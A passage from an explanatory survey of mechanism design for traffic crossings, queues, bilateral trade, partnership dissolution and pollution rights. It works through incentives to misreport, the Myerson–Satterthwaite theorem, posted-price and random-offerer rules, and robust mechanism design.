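In an example with 20 vehicles, eight take a route with a travel time of about 290, two take a very slightly slower route, and ten take routes with times of about 331.5. The drivers on the slow routes each receive about 24.8 in compensation, and all 20 drivers pay 12.4 each to fund it. The net effect is that each of the ten faster drivers pays about 12.4 and each of the ten slower drivers receives about the same amount.

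The most hurried driver on the slow routes has a cost of 0.60, and that driver's report sets the compensation for all ten vehicles there. If the driver reports a little more, but not enough to move to a faster route, the compensation rises. The driver receives the full increase in their own compensation and pays a twentieth of the total increase for the ten vehicles, which is half as much, so they keep the other half as profit.

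#### How much drivers gain by exaggerating

When two drivers meet at the crossing, the one who goes first pays the other driver half of what that driver reported. If delay costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 dollar and the other driver reports honestly, a driver whose cost is θ does best to report (1 + 2θ)/3. A driver with a cost of 20 cents would report about 47 cents.

The incentive to overstate shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a driver in a group of n raises their report r slightly. Their compensation rises if they keep their place, and if they move up a place, they save time worth θ per minute at a price of r per minute. For uniformly distributed costs, the combined effect is proportional to (θ − r) + (1 − r)/n, regardless of travel times. The best report is therefore (1 + nθ)/(n + 1), which overstates the true cost by (1 − θ)/(n + 1). A driver whose time is worth nothing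 would overstate by a third of the range of possible costs in a group of two, but by only 1/161 of it in a group of 160.

Wang and colleagues define *expected incentive compatibility* to mean that no driver gains by lying, on average over the other drivers' costs and the routes. Their Theorem 8 proves a partial version: if costs are uniformly distributed, a driver never gains on average by understating their cost, or by overstating it by at least 2/n of the range, where n is the number of drivers. For example, with 20 drivers whose time is worth between $10 and $30 an hour, nobody gains on average by adding $2 or more an hour to their true cost.

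This limit is correct when the gaps between successive travel times are equal on average, but can fail otherwise. Suppose that nine of ten drivers get equally fast routes and one gets a slow route. A driver whose time is worth nothing then gains slightly by reporting 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is above the theorem's limit of 0.2.

Small exaggerations can still be profitable, so Wang and colleagues let drivers choose only from a list of evenly spaced values. If the steps are at least 2/n of the range, where n is the number of vehicles, exaggerating by even one step is unprofitable. They tested this with 160 vehicles, costs between 0.1 and 0.9, and steps of 0.01, exactly 2/160 of the range. Travel times were random numbers between 50 and 60. For each pair of true and reported costs, they drew 159 other drivers at random, calculated the gain from the false report, and repeated this 100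 times. On average, no false report did better than the truth.

The list works by making small lies impossible. A driver whose true cost lies between two steps will choose the higher one, so the reported costs are only approximate. This matters little with 160 vehicles, but a group of 20 could have only ten steps, each a tenth of the range.

Another part of the scheme brings back the incentive to lie. The computers' plan may make a group's average trip longer, and its members might then refuse to take part. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues pay each driver their reported cost multiplied by the increase in the group's average travel time, plus a small bonus. This payment grows with the driver's own report, but the proof of Theorem 8 leaves it out. If the average trip gets one minute longer and the routes are spread evenly over ten minutes, drivers do best to overstate their cost by about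 a tenth of the range, and a larger group doesn't reduce this. In groups whose average trip gets shorter, drivers pay in proportion to their reported cost, so they have a reason to understate it.

#### What exact truthfulness would cost

Wang and colleagues accept approximate honesty because, they write, Green and Laffont showed in 1979 that no payment rule can combine truthfulness, a balanced budget and freedom from envy. This is true of most sets of routes. With three drivers and routes of 10, 11 and 14 minutes, Groves payments cannot balance, for the same reason as in the queue where the clerk takes a break. But if the routes are equally spaced and there are at least three drivers, the balanced queue rule has all three properties. In the line at the counter, each place costs 50 cents more than the one behind it. Gus would pay that to save a minute he values at 90 cents, Ivo would not,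 and Hana doesn't mind either way. In longer lines, the price of moving up one place always lies between the waiting costs of the people in those two places, so nobody wants to swap.

For other sets of routes, a designer can charge VCG payments without refunds. Honesty is then best whatever the others report, and nobody envies anyone else, but the money leaves the group. The designer can instead require only that honesty pay best on average and use expected-externality payments, which balance but can leave people envious. For example, when drivers with costs of 80 and 50 cents a minute meet under the half-square rule, the one who waits would rather swap places and payments, because the swap would cost 39 cents (twice the 19.5 cents that changes hands) and save a minute worth 50 cents. Such envy arises in about 52 per cent of meetings. A price that depends on both reports can remove it at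 this crossing, but the designer has to fit that price to the distribution of costs.

Exaggeration can also cause the envy that Wang and colleagues want to avoid. Under their rule, it is an equilibrium at the crossing for both drivers to report (1 + 2θ)/3. The more hurried driver still goes first. But if the true costs are 55 and 50 cents, the reports are 70 and 67 cents, and the first driver pays 33 cents. That driver would rather wait and receive 33 cents, for a loss of only 22 cents. In a third of all meetings, the driver who goes first would prefer to swap.

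### When cost does not grow with the minutes

In all these mechanisms, people report a single number, the cost of a minute or an hour of delay. Evidence from Los Angeles suggests that many drivers pay for something besides the time they save. In *The Value of Urgency*, Bento, Roth and Waxman (2020) studied motorway lanes on which the toll changes every five minutes with demand. Drivers can see the toll before they enter. The average morning user paid $3.73 to save 4.3 minutes, which would be about $52 an hour if they were paying only for time.

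Bento and colleagues compared the tolls drivers paid with the minutes saved and with how much more predictable the trip became. They estimated that time was worth only $8.19 an hour, or about 59 cents for the average trip. Most of the average toll, $3.24 or 87 per cent, did not depend on the minutes saved, and they interpret this part as the value of not being late. Drivers could have misjudged the time they were saving, but the estimate went up after the operator put up signs showing the expected savings.

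The 87 per cent doesn't apply to drivers in general, because the data cover only people who chose to pay, many of whom were probably running late. The tolls also come from a formula based on how full the lanes are, so part of the fixed amount may reflect that formula. Still, the finding fits the common experience that a few minutes hardly matter until they make someone miss an appointment.

This makes no difference at the two-driver crossing, where there are only two possible waits, but it matters in longer lines. Suppose Hana is catching a bus. Waiting one minute costs her nothing, but waiting two makes her miss the bus, which costs her $1. Gus and Ivo still have costs of 90 and 20 cents per minute. Hana wants the second place, which she gets with any report between 20 and 90 cents. If she reports $1, she goes first and pays 90 cents more for a minute she doesn't need, and Gus waits needlessly.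 If she reports 50 cents, the average cost of her two minutes, she gets the place she wants, but she would miss the bus if Ivo's cost were 60 cents. No single cost per minute describes her situation, and her best report depends on what the others report.

The clerk can solve this by asking for the cost of each possible wait. Groves payments still make honesty best whatever the others report, because that incentive doesn't depend on the shape of anyone's costs. Exact balance is harder to keep. If each person's cost grows with the square of the wait, Groves payments can balance with four or more people but not with three. If everybody has the same deadline and cares only about meeting it, the payments cannot balance, however many people there are.

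Delays of a few seconds at an intersection may be less of a problem. Each extra second makes a driver who isn't sure of arriving on time a little more likely to be late, so the expected cost may rise roughly in proportion to the delay. Deligkas and colleagues point out that drivers may not know their cost per minute. They suggest offering a menu instead, such as one price to cross in 30 seconds and twice that price to cross in 20.

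### Electric cars at a charging station

*Scheduling the Charge of Temporally Flexible Electric Vehicles* (El Amrani, Horel and colleagues, 2025) studies a charging station that cannot charge all its cars at full speed at once. Each driver reports when they want to leave, how much charge they want, and how much they would mind a delay or an incomplete charge. A computer decides when each battery charges, whether it sends power back to the grid, and when the driver can leave. The cost of a delay grows with the square of its length, so a two-hour delay costs four times as much as a one-hour delay.

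Drivers make VCG payments, so honesty should be best whatever the others report. But the computer finds its schedules with an approximate method, whose costs were 2.4 per cent above the lowest possible on average. As Deligkas and colleagues note, VCG payments cannot guarantee honesty when the schedule isn't optimal, so some lies might still bring a small gain. The payments also might not cover the cost of the electricity, although the station made a profit on average in the simulations.

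The squared cost is an assumption too. El Amrani and colleagues took drivers' costs from a survey that asked how much money people would want for leaving an hour later, and the average answer was $31. Because the survey asked about only one length of delay, we cannot tell from it how the cost changes with the length. A half-hour delay would cost about $8 if the cost grows with the square of the delay, and about $15 if it grows in proportion.

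They also measured how much it helps to know each driver's cost of delay. They simulated five cars at a crowded station, using the costs from the survey, and compared a computer that had every driver's cost with one that had only the average. Knowing the individual costs reduced the total cost by 0.15 per cent, because most drivers had asked for between $30 and $34. They then changed the data so that half the drivers didn't mind waiting and the other half minded about twice as much as before. Knowing each driver's cost then reduced the total by 34 per cent.

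## Balanced budgets and voluntary participation

Balanced payment rules work only if people take part, but someone who already knows their own type may do better by staying out, depending on what happens if they refuse. At the two-driver crossing, a driver of type θ has expected utility −θ + θ²/2 + 1/6 under the half-square rule when both drivers are honest.

Suppose that the drivers toss a coin if either of them refuses the rule. The toss costs a driver θ/2 on average, so taking part is better than refusing by

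1/6 − θ(1 − θ)/2.

This gain is smallest for a driver of type 0.5, who expects to wait half a minute either way. That driver pays 12.5 cents and receives 16.7 cents on average, for a gain of about 4.2 cents. Every other type gains more, up to 16.7 cents for drivers of type 0 or 1, so everyone takes part.

Suppose that a road sign gives the northbound driver the right of way, and the sign still applies if either driver refuses to take part. A northbound driver of type 1 would go first anyway. Under the half-square rule, that driver still goes first but pays 50 cents and receives 16.7 cents on average, for an average loss of 33.3 cents. Among southbound drivers, type 0 gains the least from the rule. That driver waits either way and ends up 16.7 cents ahead on average.

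The officer can add a fixed payment from the southbound driver to the northbound one, but if it is more than 16.7 cents, the southbound drivers who value a minute least will refuse. Whatever its size, the worst-off northbound and southbound types together lose 16.7 cents on average by taking part. Even with a payment of 16.7 cents, a northbound driver who values a minute at more than about 42 cents does better to refuse.

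### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The sign gives the northbound driver the right to go first, which the southbound driver might buy. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can avoid the shortfall in trades like this one.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a seller with one object and a possible buyer. Each trader's value is drawn independently from an interval with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap. Each trader knows only their own value, utility is quasi-linear, and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Under these conditions, no mechanism has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does and each trader, whatever their value, expects to do at least as well as without a trade. By the revelation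 principle, this result covers every kind of haggling, auction and mediation.

The original proof adds up the interim utilities that the payment formula allows. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* attributes a different proof to several later economists, which starts from an efficient and truthful rule and shows that its budget cannot balance. Groves payments make this second proof short.

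Let v₁ be the seller's value and v₂ the buyer's. If the object changes hands, the buyer pays v₁, the seller receives v₂, and an outsider covers the difference. Honest reports are then best for both traders. Each trader gains v₂ − v₁, and the outsider loses the same amount.

The outsider can try to recover this loss by charging each trader a fixed fee for taking part. Each fee can be no higher than that trader's least eager type will accept. The buyer's least eager type has the lowest possible value, a₂, and gains a₂ − v₁ when the seller's value v₁ is below a₂ and nothing otherwise. The seller's least eager type has the highest possible value, b₁, and gains v₂ − b₁ when the buyer's value v₂ is above b₁ and nothing otherwise.

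On a number line, the gain from a trade is the stretch from v₁ up to v₂. On average, the buyer's fee covers the part of this stretch below a₂, and the seller's fee covers the part above b₁. Because the intervals overlap, a₂ is below b₁, and neither fee covers the part between them, so the outsider loses money on average. No other truthful mechanism that makes the same trades can do better, because by payment equivalence its average payments can differ only in such fixed fees, which are already at their limits.

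The average length of the uncovered part is

∫ F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)) dt, with the integral running from a₂ to b₁,

where F₁(t) is the probability that the seller's value is below t and 1 − F₂(t) is the probability that the buyer's is above it. Myerson and Satterthwaite derive this as the smallest subsidy that makes efficient, voluntary trade possible. At the crossing, both values run from 0 to 1. The least eager types expect to gain nothing, so both fees are zero and the uncovered part is the whole gain. The shortfall therefore equals the expected gain from trade, which is 1/6.

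The shortfall is a smaller share of the gain when the buyer tends to value the object more. If the buyer's value is uniform between $0.50 and $1.50 and the seller's is still between $0 and $1, the average gain is 52.1 cents. The outsider can charge each trader 12.5 cents, which leaves an average shortfall of 27.1 cents. If the lowest buyer value is above the highest seller value, there is no shortfall, and any fixed price between the two works.

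The assumption of positive density matters because payment equivalence depends on it. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is $1 or $4 and the buyer's is $0 or $3, all equally likely. At a fixed price of $2, every worthwhile trade happens and nobody is worse off. But gaps between types do not guarantee efficient trade. In Myerson's example with values of $0, $20, $80 and $100, some worthwhile trades are still lost.

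The theorem also needs independent values and quasi-linear utility. If values are correlated, a designer can sometimes use the correlation to cover the shortfall. Without quasi-linear utility, Garratt and Pycia find in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their value for the object depends strongly enough on their wealth. These conditions are more likely to hold for a house than for a minute at a crossing.

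### Queues

A two-person queue in which one person already holds first place is the same problem as a sale. Gershkov and Schweinzer extend the comparison to queues of any length, in which each person's waiting cost is private and comes from the same distribution. Whatever that distribution is, balanced payments can achieve the efficient order with everyone's consent if refusal leaves people in a random order, but not if it leaves them in order of arrival or any other fixed order.

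In each case, the worst-off type is the one who expects the same wait under the new order as under the old. If the old order is random, this is the type with the median cost. If the old order is order of arrival, the worst-off type depends on the person's place, and has the highest possible cost for someone at the front and the lowest for someone at the back.

Gershkov and Schweinzer explain the failure by looking at the person at the front, who can only sell their place and will not give it up to someone in slightly more of a hurry for a slightly higher price. In a random queue, nobody knows in advance whether they will buy or sell an earlier place.

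If waiting costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 dollar a minute, reordering a queue of n people who stand in order of arrival saves n(n − 1)/12 dollars on average. Getting every type to take part voluntarily, however, requires n/12 dollars more than the queue can raise from its own members. This shortfall equals the whole saving when there are two people, half of it when there are three, and a ninth of it when there are ten. An airport or clinic that put 83 cents into each queue of ten would therefore make a saving of $7.50 possible. If refusal leads to a random order rather than the order of arrival, even the worst-off type gains (n − 1)/24 dollars by taking part.

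For three or more people, the balanced queue rule used for Gus, Hana and Ivo has the same average payments as the expected-externality rule, so it passes the participation test in exactly the same cases.

Gershkov and Schweinzer apply their model to waiting lists in Britain's National Health Service. Private patients often use the same doctors and equipment but pay the provider to skip the wait. A balanced rule would instead give their money to the patients who wait longer because of them. The theorem means, however, that some patients near the top of the list would still refuse to take part.

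### Shared ownership

Many cases fall between a coin toss and a firm right of way. Suppose that after a refusal the northbound driver goes first with probability r. The worst-off northbound type under the half-square rule is then θ = r, whose net gain is 1/6 − r²/2. The worst-off southbound type is 1 − r, whose net gain is 1/6 − (1 − r)²/2. These gains sum to at least zero when r is between about 21 and 79 per cent. If the sign favours the northbound driver three times in four, for instance, a fixed payment of 11.5 to 13.5 cents from the southbound driver to the northbound driver makes every type on both sides willing to take part.

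*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who jointly own an asset that should go to one of them, such as a family house after a divorce. Each partner's value for the asset is private and drawn from the same distribution. If the partners own equal shares, a payment rule can always give the asset to whoever values it most, with balanced payments and everyone's consent. No payment rule can do this if one person owns the whole asset. This extends the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem to sales with several buyers whose values come from the same distribution as the seller's.

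The worst-off partner is the one who expects to end up with exactly their present share. This partner expects to be neither a buyer nor a seller, so they have no reason to overstate or understate their value. All other partners do, and the mechanism has to leave them some profit so that they report honestly. A sole owner can only sell, so the worst-off sole owner is the one who values the asset most and would need a very high price to part with it.

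With uniform values, two partners can dissolve their partnership efficiently if neither owns more than 79 per cent. The limit rises to 82 per cent with 20 partners and 88 per cent with 200. Efficient dissolution is possible for 58 per cent of all possible ownership splits with two partners, 93 per cent with four and 99 per cent with six. Cramton and colleagues prove that any partnership with more than one owner can be dissolved efficiently under some distribution of values, but their proof relies on a very unusual distribution.

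Cramton and colleagues also replace reports with bids. The highest bidder gets the asset, and each partner pays their own bid less the average of the others' bids. Two equal partners with uniformly distributed values will each bid half the square of their value, so the auction reproduces the half-square rule and the designer doesn't have to derive it. When shares are unequal, large owners also receive a fixed payment in advance. To calculate that payment, the designer must know the distribution of values, which Cramton and colleagues admit is disappointing.

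Their work began with the American government's plan to award mobile-telephone licences by lottery. Before the draw, each of the n applicants has a 1/n chance of winning, so they are in effect equal partners and could agree to share the prize and then bid among themselves for it. After the draw, the winner is the sole owner, and a resale market cannot be relied on to pass the licence to the applicant who values it most.

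Three or more equal partners do not need to know the distribution of values if they accept that the asset sometimes goes to a partner who does not value it most. Under the random-exclusion auction described earlier, each partner always does at least as well on average as by keeping an equal share of the asset. If three partners have values of 9, 6 and 3, for example, the partner with the value of 6 has a one-in-three chance of buying the asset for 3, which is a gain of 3, and a one-in-three chance of being left out and receiving 3. The average gain is 2, which is a third of 6.

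All these results assume that each partner's value depends only on their own information. Moldovanu's *How to Dissolve a Partnership* surveys cases where one partner also knows something about what the asset is worth to the others. In these cases, differences in what the partners know play a major part, and unequal shares are no longer the main obstacle.

### Who holds the right to pollute

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when bargaining costs little, people will reach an efficient outcome whoever initially holds the legal rights. But when the parties have private information, the initial rights matter. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) studies this for a factory whose pollution affects everyone in a town. The firm knows its own profits, and each resident knows how much they mind the pollution.

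If the firm has the right to pollute, the residents have to pay it to stop, and each of them gains by claiming not to mind much. Suppose that the harm to each of 1,000 residents is uniform between $0 and $1, and that closing the factory would cost the firm 40 cents per resident. Closing it is almost certainly efficient, because the average harm will be close to 50 cents. But one resident's report almost never changes the decision, so the town can hardly charge more to people who report more harm. Because participation is voluntary, it also cannot charge anyone much more than the least bothered resident would pay, which is almost nothing, so it cannot raise the 40 cents per resident. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that voluntary bargaining of this kind fails as the group grows.

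If every resident has a right to clean air, the firm must compensate each of them, so they all gain by exaggerating the harm rather than understating it. Rafael Rob showed in 1989 that in a large town the claims add up to more than the firm can pay, so production stops even when it is worth more than the harm it does.

Neeman's solution divides the right between the firm and the residents. The firm may produce up to some fraction of its capacity without the residents' consent, and any resident may veto production above that. A resident might now either pay for cleaner air or be paid to accept dirtier air, so the temptation to understate the harm offsets the temptation to overstate it, much as it does for a partner with a medium-sized share.

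In one of Neeman's examples, with 15 residents, efficient voluntary bargaining is possible if the firm has the right to use between 53.1 and 53.8 per cent of its capacity. Neeman argues that because a range of rights works, a legislature can set them for broad classes of cases. But this range is less than one percentage point wide, which leaves the legislature little room for error. If the returns to production and clean air diminish slightly faster, no division of the right works.

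In such cases an arbitrator can impose the efficient decision on people who would rather refuse. Neeman measures the coercion by how much worse off they become than if they had kept their rights. In towns of similar residents, with a firm whose profits are publicly known, this loss shrinks exponentially as the town grows. The average harm in a large town is predictable, so the efficient decision is almost certain in advance. If rights are set close to that decision, imposing it makes nobody much worse off.

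### The best rule that balances

When no efficient rule is possible, a designer can look for the balanced, voluntary rule that keeps the most gains. At the crossing with a road sign, truthfulness and participation require the southbound driver's cost to exceed the northbound driver's by at least 50 cents on average across completed trades. If the drivers trade whenever there is anything to gain, the average gap is only 33.3 cents, so the officer has to block some trades. The best ones to block are those with the smallest gaps, because they add least to the total gain. If the drivers swap places only when the gap is at least 25 cents, the average gap is exactly 50 cents.

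Under this rule, the drivers swap in 9 of every 32 meetings instead of 16. They gain 9/64 of a dollar per meeting on average, which is 27/32 of what they would gain under full efficiency. The sign still costs them about 2.6 cents per meeting.

For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite find the best rule by adjusting the traders' values before comparing them. The seller's adjusted value is v₁ + αF₁(v₁)/f₁(v₁) and the buyer's is v₂ − α(1 − F₂(v₂))/f₂(v₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the probability densities. The trade goes ahead if the buyer's adjusted value is higher. The adjustments reflect the payments needed to keep reports honest. If a seller with a given value can trade, every seller with a lower value could claim that value, and the mechanism has to pay them enough not to. The designer chooses the smallest α between 0 and 1 that balances the budget, which is 1/3 in the uniform case.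 This method requires the adjusted values to rise with the true ones, as they do for many common distributions.

A simple bargaining game can reach this optimum. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a game in which both traders name a price simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium of the uniform case, the seller asks for two-thirds of their value plus 25 cents, and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus 8.3 cents. A northbound driver of type 0.4 asks for 51.7 cents. A southbound driver of type 0.6 offers 48.3 cents, so they don't trade, even though a swap would produce a gain of 20 cents. A southbound driver of type 0.7 offers 55 cents and buys the place for 53.3 cents. No equilibrium of any voluntary game without outside money does better, although this game also has equilibria that do worse.

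*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any independent distributions of the seller's cost and the buyer's value, the best balanced and voluntary rule keeps at least half of the possible gains from trade, and in some cases barely more than half. Earlier results had placed this guarantee between 31.7 and 73.6 per cent. In the cases near one half, the seller has a good chance of the lowest possible cost and the buyer a good chance of the highest possible value. Trades between those two types bring in a surplus, which pays for some other trades but not for those between a middling-cost seller and a middling-value buyer.

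### Posted prices and final offers

The best rule depends on the whole distribution of values, and a simpler one may be easier to defend. The officer could post a price of 50 cents for the first place and let the drivers swap if both are willing. They then swap in a quarter of meetings, when their values differ by 50 cents on average, and get three-quarters of the possible gains. Neither driver has to think about what the other will do.

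A posted price is essentially the only mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy, never leaves a trader with a loss, and always has the buyer pay exactly what the seller receives. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) explain why in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*. With the buyer's report fixed, the amount the seller gets for a trade cannot depend on the seller's own report, or the seller would name whichever value brings the most money. Likewise, the amount the buyer pays cannot depend on the buyer's report. Since the two amounts are the same, they depend on neither report.

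How well a posted price does in the worst case depends on whether we measure gains from trade or welfare. *Gains from trade* are the buyer's value minus the seller's when the object changes hands. *Welfare* is the value of the object to whoever ends up with it. If a seller who values a painting at $100 fails to sell it to a buyer who values it at $110, they lose all of the gains from trade but only 9 per cent of the welfare.

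*The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best posted price keeps at least 73.8 per cent of the greatest possible welfare, and that no higher guarantee is possible. No fixed share of the gains from trade can be guaranteed in all cases. If the possible gains are on average as large as the seller's value for the object, the guarantee is 54 per cent of them. It falls to 36 per cent if they are a tenth as large and to 26 per cent if they are a hundredth. Posted prices usually do worst when the buyer nearly always has an ordinary value and very rarely an enormous one. A low price then excludes sellers with higher costs, who could have sold to the rare buyer, while a high price excludes the ordinary buyer.

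Letting a trader choose the price can do better. Under the *random-offerer* rule, a coin toss picks one trader to make a single offer, which the other accepts or refuses. A northbound driver of type 0.4 who wins the toss asks for 70 cents, halfway between 40 cents and a dollar. The drivers again keep three-quarters of the gains, but this rule, unlike a posted price, guarantees a minimum share of the gains whatever the distributions. Researchers raised the proven guarantee from 12 per cent in 2022 to about 32 per cent, and *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (Bei, Wu and Zhou, 2026) then raised it to 1/e, or 36.8 per cent. The paper also shows that this figure is exact for a version of the rule in markets with many traders and limits on who can trade with whom.

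It is still unknown exactly what share of the gains from trade the random-offerer mechanism keeps in the worst case with one buyer and one seller. Shang (2026), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, studies cases in which the mechanism loses more than half of the gains. According to Liu and colleagues, it keeps 43.7 per cent in the worst case found so far.

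Dobzinski and Shaulker always let the buyer make the offer, but the offer cannot be below a reserve price. Without the reserve, a buyer with a high value may bid too low in the hope of a better price and lose a valuable trade. With the right reserve, the rule achieves at least 74.6 per cent of the maximum welfare, slightly more than any posted price can guarantee. The seller only has to accept or refuse, so only the buyer needs beliefs about the other trader, but the designer needs both traders' value distributions to find the right reserve.

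| Rule | Share of gains, uniform values | Guarantee for any independent values |
|---|---|---|
| Best balanced, voluntary rule | 84% | 50% of gains |
| Posted price | 75% | 73.8% of welfare; no fixed share of gains |
| Random offerer | 75% | At least 36.8% of gains, at most 43.7% |
| Buyer's offer with a reserve price | 75% | At least 74.6% of welfare |

Traders can also benefit from a rule that wastes money, with the buyer paying more than the seller receives and nobody getting the difference. This never helps them if honesty only has to be best on average. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) found in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* that it can help them enormously if honesty must be a dominant strategy and the rule can use chance. Without waste, a posted price has to be the same for both traders. Separate prices let the object change hands both when the two values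 are low and when they are high, but waste some money when the values are far apart. Such rules still cannot guarantee any fixed share of the gains from trade.

### Money from outside

Efficient trade becomes possible if an outsider covers the shortfall. At the crossing with a road sign, the highway authority would have to put in 16.7 cents per meeting. Most of this is a transfer to the drivers, who could already get 27/32 of the gains without it. The better order of crossing adds only 2.6 cents, so the subsidy is not worthwhile if raising a dollar in taxes wastes more than about 16 cents.

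Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a profit-seeking broker through whom the two traders must deal. In the uniform case, the broker does best by allowing a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 50 cents. The broker offers the seller the buyer's value less 50 cents and offers the buyer the seller's value plus 50 cents. This rule achieves only half of the possible gains from trade, and the broker takes half of those.

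### Meeting again

People who expect to deal with each other again may accept a loss today for the sake of later gains. Suppose the same two drivers keep meeting at the crossing with the sign and draw new, independent costs each time. A driver who refuses the half-square rule once is bound by the sign from then on. The southbound driver also pays the northbound one a fixed 25 cents at each meeting. A northbound driver of type 1 then loses 8.3 cents today but expects to gain 8.3 cents at each later meeting, and a southbound driver of type 0 is in the same position. Both therefore accept the rule if the expected number of later meetings is at least one. No efficient, balanced rule can keep both drivers participating if that number is lower.

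This calculation depends on costs changing over time. If each driver's cost stays the same, repetition does not help, because the least eager drivers know they will be the least eager every time. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* gives the exact conditions for efficient trade between a buyer and a seller whose values change gradually, when either may leave at the start of any period. Impatience and persistent values both make efficient trade harder to achieve.

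A broker who can lend money between periods, but may quit when future losses look likely, does not widen these conditions if the traders see each other's past reports. The broker does help if each trader can spy on the other's current value. In one version, the traders pay the broker a fee that depends on their reports in the previous period, and the broker then runs a VCG rule, under which a trader who knows the other's report still has no reason to lie.

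### Linking many decisions

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein (2007) proposed eliciting honest reports by limiting the number of high reports people can make, rather than charging for them. Over a large number of similar decisions, each person can make only as many high reports as expected from the distribution of types.

Suppose the two drivers will meet 100 times and each receives 100 cards, numbered 1 to 100. Each plays one card at every meeting, and the driver with the higher card goes first. Each card can be played only once, so a driver who plays the 100 on a relaxed day cannot play it on an urgent one. If a driver knows all 100 costs in advance and the opponent's cards are equally likely to come in any order, the best plan is to play the highest card on the most urgent day, the next highest on the second most urgent, and so on. The order of crossing is then nearly efficient, because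 the ranking of 100 costs gives almost as much information as the costs themselves. With a single meeting, each driver would have one card, and the rule would be a coin toss.

Linking also makes people more willing to take part. With the road sign in place, the card rule costs the northbound driver an average of about 16.7 cents per meeting and saves the southbound driver about 33.3 cents. Over 100 meetings, almost every driver's average will be close to these figures, so a fixed payment of 25 cents per meeting from the southbound driver to the northbound driver leaves nearly everyone better off. The type least eager to take part is now very unlikely to occur, because nobody is likely to be in a great hurry 100 times in a row.

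The method needs many similar and independent decisions, and the designer has to know how often each type should occur. If southbound drivers tend to be in more of a hurry, for instance, identical sets of cards will send too many northbound drivers first. A driver who learns how urgent each trip is only on the day has to guess how urgent later trips will be, so some high cards will be wasted.

### Markets with many traders

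Voluntary bargaining over clean air breaks down when there are many participants, but markets in ordinary goods work better. In both cases, one person's report has little effect on the overall outcome. A resident who understates their dislike of pollution breathes the same air and pays less, whereas a buyer who understates the value of a bicycle in a large market hardly moves the price and may not get the bicycle.

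Cramton and colleagues cite a calculation by Thomas Gresik and Mark Satterthwaite for traders who each want to buy or sell one unit and whose values are uniformly distributed. With six buyers and six sellers, a voluntary mechanism with a balanced budget can achieve 99.31 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 84 per cent with one buyer and one seller. If each trader can hold several units, and the two sellers start with equal stocks, full efficiency is possible with only two traders on each side. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists many later proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

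## When beliefs are wrong, correlated or vague

The officer at the crossing calculated the half-square charge by assuming that waiting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 dollar. Drivers may believe something else, and whether an honest report pays them best on average depends on their own beliefs.

Suppose a driver of type θ expects an honest opponent whose cost has probability density g(x). If the driver raises the report slightly above r, the chance of going first rises at the rate g(r), which is worth θg(r) to the driver, and the charge rises at the rate r. The gain and the added charge are equal at the best report, so θg(r) = r. If the driver believes costs are spread evenly, g is 1 everywhere and the best report is θ.

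Now suppose the driver thinks hurried opponents are slightly more common, with g(x) = 1 + 0.2(2x − 1). This density rises from 0.8 for the most relaxed opponents to 1.2 for the most hurried. The condition becomes θ(0.8 + 0.4r) = r, which gives

r = 0.8θ/(1 − 0.4θ).

A driver of type 0.8 reports about 0.94, and one of type 0.2 reports about 0.17. Drivers with types above half a dollar exaggerate because each increase in their report overtakes more opponents than the charge accounts for, and those below it understate for the opposite reason. The lies are much larger than the gains. For example, the driver of type 0.8 adds 14 cents to the true cost and gains about 0.7 of a cent.

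With a density of 2x, the lies become extreme. Raising the report slightly changes the driver's expected payoff at the rate 2θr − r, or (2θ − 1)r. For any type above 1/2, this is positive at every report above 0, so the driver reports 1. For any type below 1/2, it is negative, so the driver reports 0. A driver of type 0.8 gains almost 11 cents by reporting 1 instead of 0.8. If this density is the true one and each driver expects the other to be honest, they report the same number in five meetings out of eight on average, and the officer has to toss a coin.

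Drivers who know the true density may also foresee each other's lies. If the officer accepts reports above a dollar, there is an equilibrium in which a driver of type θ reports about 1.15 × θ^1.5. These reports aren't honest, but they still rise with cost, so the more hurried driver goes first. The partnership auction of Cramton and colleagues works the same way, so its designer doesn't need to know the distribution. The drivers must agree on the distribution, though. If one believes that costs are spread evenly and the other that hurried drivers are common, they distort their reports differently and the wrong driver sometimes goes first.

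### Rules that work for any beliefs

The economist Robert Wilson argued in the 1980s that the theory of trading rules relied too heavily on such details. According to *Mechanism design with maxmin agents* (Wolitzky, 2016), economists usually interpret his argument as a call for mechanisms that perform well in a wide range of environments.

An officer who takes this advice to the limit wants honesty to be each driver's best choice whatever that driver believes. A driver might be nearly certain that the other will report 50 cents, so honesty has to be the best response to a report of 50 cents. The same holds for every other report, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. Economists usually trace this point to Ledyard. At the crossing, this requirement rules out the half-square charge and every other balanced rule that always sends the more hurried driver first.

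The officer in this argument asks each driver only for a cost, but could also ask what each driver believes and fit the payments to the answers. Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), allowed for this by defining a person's type to include their preferences and their beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. They asked when a goal that is reachable in equilibrium for every such set of types is also reachable with ex post truthfulness, which with private values is the same as dominance. The two requirements are equivalent if the goal names a single outcome for each combination of preferences, or if utility is quasi-linear and payments are unrestricted.

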